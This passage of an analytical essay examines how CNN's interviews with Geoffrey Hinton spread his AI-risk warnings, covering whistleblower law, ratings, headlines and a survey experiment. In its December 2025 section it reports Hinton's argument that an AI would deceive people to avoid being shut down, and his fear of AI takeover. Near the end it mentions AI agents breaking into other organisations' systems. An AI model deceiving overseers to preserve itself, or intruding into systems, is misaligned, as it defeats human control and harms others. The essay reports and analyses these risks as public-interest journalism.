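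For Hinton, leaving first was a sensible way to warn. He gave up a job he was ready to leave and gained more freedom to speak. He mainly risked his scientific reputation. According to Toronto Life, Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his dealings with the media at Google, advised him before he went public that the warnings could overshadow his achievements. Hinton was unmoved, saying, "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it."

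Quitting before speaking out is much worse as general advice than it was for Hinton. Most employees who quit lose their income and their access to evidence, and very few will be interviewed by CNN.

### Protection for employees who want to warn

Gebru told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that researchers inside technology companies needed labour and whistleblower protection. Hinton later came to a similar view, and in October 2023 he and 23 other experts published an open letter that urged governments, among other things, to protect whistleblowers by law.

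He also endorsed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Leaving before speaking, as Hinton did, may not make an employee any freer to criticize the company if they have signed an agreement that forbids it.

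California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who manage critical safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and it covers cases in which a model escapes its developer's control.

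These provisions would not have helped Gebru, because the harms in her paper are not catastrophes of that kind. Nor would they have covered Hinton's interview, because he was giving a general opinion to a television audience. If a safety engineer had evidence that a model was escaping control, SB 53 would now protect them for reporting it to the attorney general but not for taking it to a journalist like Tapper.

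## How far did cable news amplify the warning?

CNN helped to spread Hinton's warning, but the warning was already news when he appeared on The Lead. Korn credited The New York Times with the story in her article for CNN. Fortune published Prakash's report at 1:55 pm Eastern time on Monday 1 May. Taylor (2023) wrote about the "nightmare scenario" in the same magazine at 7:55 the next morning, almost nine hours before Tapper's interview began.

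Few people saw the interview live. According to Mediaite's *Cable News Ratings Wednesday May 3*, CNN's most-watched programme on 2 May was Anderson Cooper's, with 594,000 viewers, so The Lead must have reached fewer than one American in 500. The Lead had more viewers the next day, with 721,000 at 4 pm and 810,000 at 5 pm, but CNN was covering a shooting at an Atlanta medical centre and the manhunt for the gunman. Even then, MSNBC had about twice as many viewers as CNN at 4 pm.

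CNN's ratings were poor in May 2023. Adweek reported that the network averaged 416,000 viewers across the day, against 736,000 for MSNBC and 1.09 million for Fox News. The audience when Hinton came on, 42 minutes into the hour, could have been somewhat higher or lower than CNN's average. If the interview reached a large public, it did so mainly because of how CNN and others used the recording afterwards.

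### How the interview travelled

Korn's article provides the clearest evidence that the warning spread. CNN sells its stories to local broadcasters, and at least two of them, KEYT in Santa Barbara, California, and KTVZ in Bend, Oregon, put this one on their websites under her headline about blowing the whistle. This shows that their readers had access to the article, but not how many read it.

Korn also drew on that day's CNN This Morning, where Steve Wozniak had warned that "tricking is going to be a lot easier" with AI. Tapper played Hinton a clip of Wozniak calling for regulation. Wozniak was worried about people using AI to deceive others, which is a different danger from machines taking control, but in Korn's article the two famous technologists seemed to be raising the same alarm.

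The trade publication BigDATAwire also covered the interview, naming Tapper and quoting Hinton at length. Its headline used Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons to show how bad the threat was, although he had offered it as a reason to expect China and the United States to cooperate. The article then cited Stanford's AI Index, which reported that 36% of surveyed researchers in natural language processing thought that artificial general intelligence "could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". The BigDATAwire article included Hinton's full remark about cooperation further down.

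Public radio listeners had less chance of doing so. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Brooke Gladstone introduces a conversation she recorded with Hinton in January 2023, while he was still at Google. She explains that he has since left, and the programme cuts to him saying that he wanted to blow the whistle. Gladstone doesn't name CNN, but the words match the Tapper interview almost exactly, so CNN is very probably the source. The producers joined two of his answers and cut his admission that he had no solutions and his hope of an agreement with China. Listeners therefore heard "It's like nuclear weapons" without any hint that he had meant the comparison as a reason for optimism.

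The edit also placed the May warning before a much calmer interview from January. Gladstone asked Hinton which uses of AI concerned him, and he named autonomous weapons. When she asked how AI might ultimately affect people's lives, he said that was more than five years off and he had no idea.

The warning travelled well beyond technology news. In *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, Allyn played a recording from a conference in Beverly Hills that May, in which the rapper Snoop Dogg recalled that "the old dude that created AI" had said it was not safe. Hinton told Allyn that the clip made him laugh. Snoop Dogg didn't say where he had heard the warning, and it could have been from CNN, the Times, the BBC or a friend. His summary, that AIs have "got their own minds", isn't close enough to anything Hinton told Tapper to show whether he heard it on CNN.

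### The headline about killing humans

CNN gave its online clip a much more frightening title than Korn gave her article. In the clip's title, the "Godfather of AI" says that "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". The stored copy of the resignation story shows this title on a CNN video, the first in a playlist of 15 about AI. The video almost certainly came from Tapper's interview, since CNN lists itself as the source, the page dates from the next morning, and the title closely follows the opening of the conversation.

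Tapper opened by telling Hinton that Hinton had spoken of AI possibly working out "a way to kill humans", and asking how it could. In CNN's transcript, Hinton never uses the word "kill", but he didn't object to it either, and went straight to manipulation and control.

The phrase "No way to stop it" in the rest of the title could refer to either of two things he did say. He said "It's not clear to me that we can solve this problem" about keeping machines under control, and "I don't think we can stop the progress" about research. The word "might" preserves some of his doubt, but CNN left out his condition that AI would first have to become much smarter than people, and his call for "a big effort" to find a solution. Someone who saw only the title could easily conclude that he had given up.

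The title fairly reflects what Hinton feared, since he had told CBS in March that it was not inconceivable for AI to wipe out humanity, but it poorly represents what he said to Tapper.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism included the headline among its examples of alarmist coverage in *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, alongside a New York Times headline about Microsoft's chatbot wanting to be alive. The article gives no separate reason for including the CNN headline, which got Hinton's words wrong but attributed a forecast to a qualified scientist, whereas the Times headline repeated a chatbot's output as if it expressed a wish.

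More broadly, the article argues that science-fiction stories shut the public out of discussions about ethics, uses of the technology and the future of work. It cites some follow-up coverage of Hinton's warnings as an example, without saying which. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society thought reporters were missing the concentration of money and power among the few people who had invested in the technology.

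Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, put much of the blame on the news business, where shrinking newsrooms compete for web traffic. The CNN clip fits that explanation well. Tapper asked the kind of questions the critics wanted, about whistleblowers, regulation and the power of technology companies, but CNN put killer AI in the clip's title.

### What the television data count

The Tow Center also measured how often television mentioned ChatGPT, using the Internet TV News Archive and a search tool from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide. From early 2023, stations ran stories about chatbots nearly every day. Business channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news did, with CNBC well ahead. Among the three big cable news networks, CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC did.

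The GDELT Project's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* shows the same imbalance. CNBC's *Squawk on the Street* alone accounted for 11.6% of mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT across six channels, while mainstream channels mentioned them little.

These numbers don't measure how much airtime the warning got, because neither source counted mentions of Hinton. Neither he nor Tapper says "ChatGPT" in CNN's transcript, so a search for that word would miss their conversation but include a CNBC discussion of what chatbots might do for Microsoft's share price. A count of mentions also can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

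### Do warnings like this change minds?

In April 2023, shortly before the interview, the Existential Risk Observatory tried to measure the effect of such coverage with a survey experiment. The nonprofit, which works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, divided 350 people in the United States into seven groups of 50 and gave each group a different article or video. One was a CNN interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for pausing AI experiments. Another was a Fox News article about Hinton's earlier "not inconceivable" remark, so his warnings were already on a rival network's website before he left Google.

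Before and after the item, participants named three events that might cause human extinction within a century. They also estimated the chance of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

| Item | Participants with higher awareness of AI as an extinction risk | Average rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | 52% | 1.5 points |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48% | 1.5 points |
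| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | 1.3 points |
| Fox News article, Hinton | about 30% | 0.9 points |

The Observatory suggested that trust explained the difference. More than 80% of participants in the Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time groups had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% in the Fox group. But the items also differed in length, format and argument, and with groups of 50, the gap between CNN and the Hinton article is about nine people. The results therefore don't establish that Hinton was a weak messenger or that CNN was a strong one.

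A more basic difficulty is that every group saw something about AI, so no comparison group watched an item on another subject. People who have just read about AI and extinction are likely to mention AI when asked again what might cause extinction, whether or not they will still be worried next week. The Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects and relied on self-reports. The results make it plausible that viewers of The Lead came away more concerned, at least briefly.

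Before seeing any of the experiment's material, 12.3% of participants in April 2023 named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, up from about 6.9% in an earlier round in December 2022. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. The two rounds used different people, so some of the increase may be chance. Still, this is the experiment's most useful result for judging the Tapper interview, because it suggests that awareness was rising quickly before Hinton spoke to Tapper. The Observatory thought publicity about ChatGPT might be the reason.

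### Do they crowd out other concerns?

In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). This contradicts some of Hinton's critics, who feared that his warning would distract people from present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about public debate, finding the claim of distraction "largely unsupported". Attention to immediate problems had not fallen, and in some cases had grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since attention to those problems might have grown faster if existential risk had not been discussed.

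Neither finding fully answers the critics, because a reader can worry about both biased software and machines taking over, but a news programme has limited airtime and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The Tapper interview is a small example of the limits on airtime. Hinton dealt with Timnit Gebru's case in a few sentences, and Tapper moved on to Wozniak.

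### The December 2025 interview

Tapper interviewed Hinton again on CNN's *State of the Union*, in an hour-long special about AI that aired on 28 December 2025. The programme opened with Hinton saying, "If we can't figure out a solution, we will be toast." That line doesn't appear in the interview that followed, which was much more measured.

When Tapper asked whether he was more or less worried than two years earlier, Hinton replied, "I'm probably more worried." He said AI had progressed even faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. He explained the deception with his familiar argument about subgoals: an AI needs to stay in existence to achieve the goals people give it, so if it believes they are trying to get rid of it, it will plan to deceive them. In 2023 he had told Tapper what a much smarter machine would do, but he now thought systems had already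 become better at deception.

Hinton compared AI's likely effect on society to that of the Industrial Revolution, which had made human strength "more or less irrelevant", and said AI would do the same to human intelligence. He expected it to replace many jobs in 2026, beyond those in call centres. He said the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and had grown from a minute's worth of coding to projects of about an hour. He predicted that in a few years AI would be able to complete software projects lasting months, and very few people would have work as software engineers.

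Tapper then raised a criticism that journalists had been making of their own trade, telling Hinton, "You and we in the media tend to focus on some of the downsides." He asked whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and Hinton said, "I don't know." The benefits Hinton listed were better health care and education, new drugs, materials that might help with climate change, and more accurate weather forecasts. He complained that people weren't putting enough work into reducing the dangers that came with them. This answer was much less quotable than "toast", and viewers who left after the opening would not have known that he was undecided.

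Hinton said that OpenAI had begun with great concern for safety but moved steadily towards profit, and that Meta had always cared more about profit. He said Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety, though it also wanted to make money. His answer about technology companies in 2023 had been more trusting.

He was also more willing to talk about regulation. He said the "very least" governments could do was require large companies to test chatbots properly before releasing them. His example was chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. He called President Trump's attempt to prevent any regulation "crazy". When Tapper asked why executives didn't stop everything after a child's death, Hinton said he didn't really know, but suspected that some were thinking of the money and others were thinking of the good AI could do. He compared the second group's reasoning to the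 argument that driverless cars will kill people, but far fewer than human drivers do.

Tapper then asked Hinton about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "takes over the world". Hinton didn't repeat or explain the figure, but said that a takeover was "a very real fear of mine" and that many others in technology, including Elon Musk, shared it.

In this programme, at least, the existential warning led into other subjects without crowding them out. Most of the rest of the hour was about harms that were already happening or close. Senator Bernie Sanders talked about lost jobs, data centres and rising electricity bills. Senator Katie Britt talked about chatbots and teenagers, and Tapper played a mother's testimony about her 14-year-old son's suicide.

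Sanders also cited Hinton on television, saying that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought. But he had met Hinton at a symposium at Georgetown University, so Hinton's influence on him had begun outside television.

### How a number changed on air

On The Lead on 12 August 2026, Phil Mattingly, standing in for Tapper, quoted the 10 to 20 per cent figure as the chance that AI would "wipe out humanity". Tapper had used it for the chance of an AI takeover. People might survive a takeover but lose control of their future, and Hinton's "maternal instincts" proposal depends on this difference between takeover and extinction.

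Hinton didn't correct the wording, but he cast doubt on the number. According to CNN's transcript, he told Mattingly that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", because nobody has dealt with anything like this before. He also said that the idea of building AI to care about people had made him "a little less scared in the last year or so". In December he had compared his worry with 2023, so the two remarks are consistent if he had become more worried since then but slightly less worried over the past year or so. Broadcasters could still produce very different headlines depending on which remark they quoted.

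### Why opinion polls can't settle the question

A Fox News poll from April 2023, cited by CJR, found that about half of US voters were not very or not at all familiar with AI programs like ChatGPT. Many people were therefore still forming a first impression when Hinton spoke out, so it is reasonable to think the coverage mattered. The poll can't show how much of any later change in opinion came from CNN.

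Fewer than 594,000 people watched the interview live, so a national poll of 1,000 adults would be expected to include only about two of them. More would have seen the clip or read Korn's article, but many of those would also have come across Hinton in the Times, on the BBC or on PBS News Hour three days later. To isolate CNN's effect, a pollster would have had to question the same people before and after 2 May and find out what each had watched.

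Polls from 2026 are even harder to link to the broadcast. By then Americans had used chatbots for three more years, and had heard about children's deaths and about AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaking into other organisations' systems. Anyone who told a pollster that year that AI was dangerous had many reasons to think so that were unrelated to a five-minute television interview in 2023.
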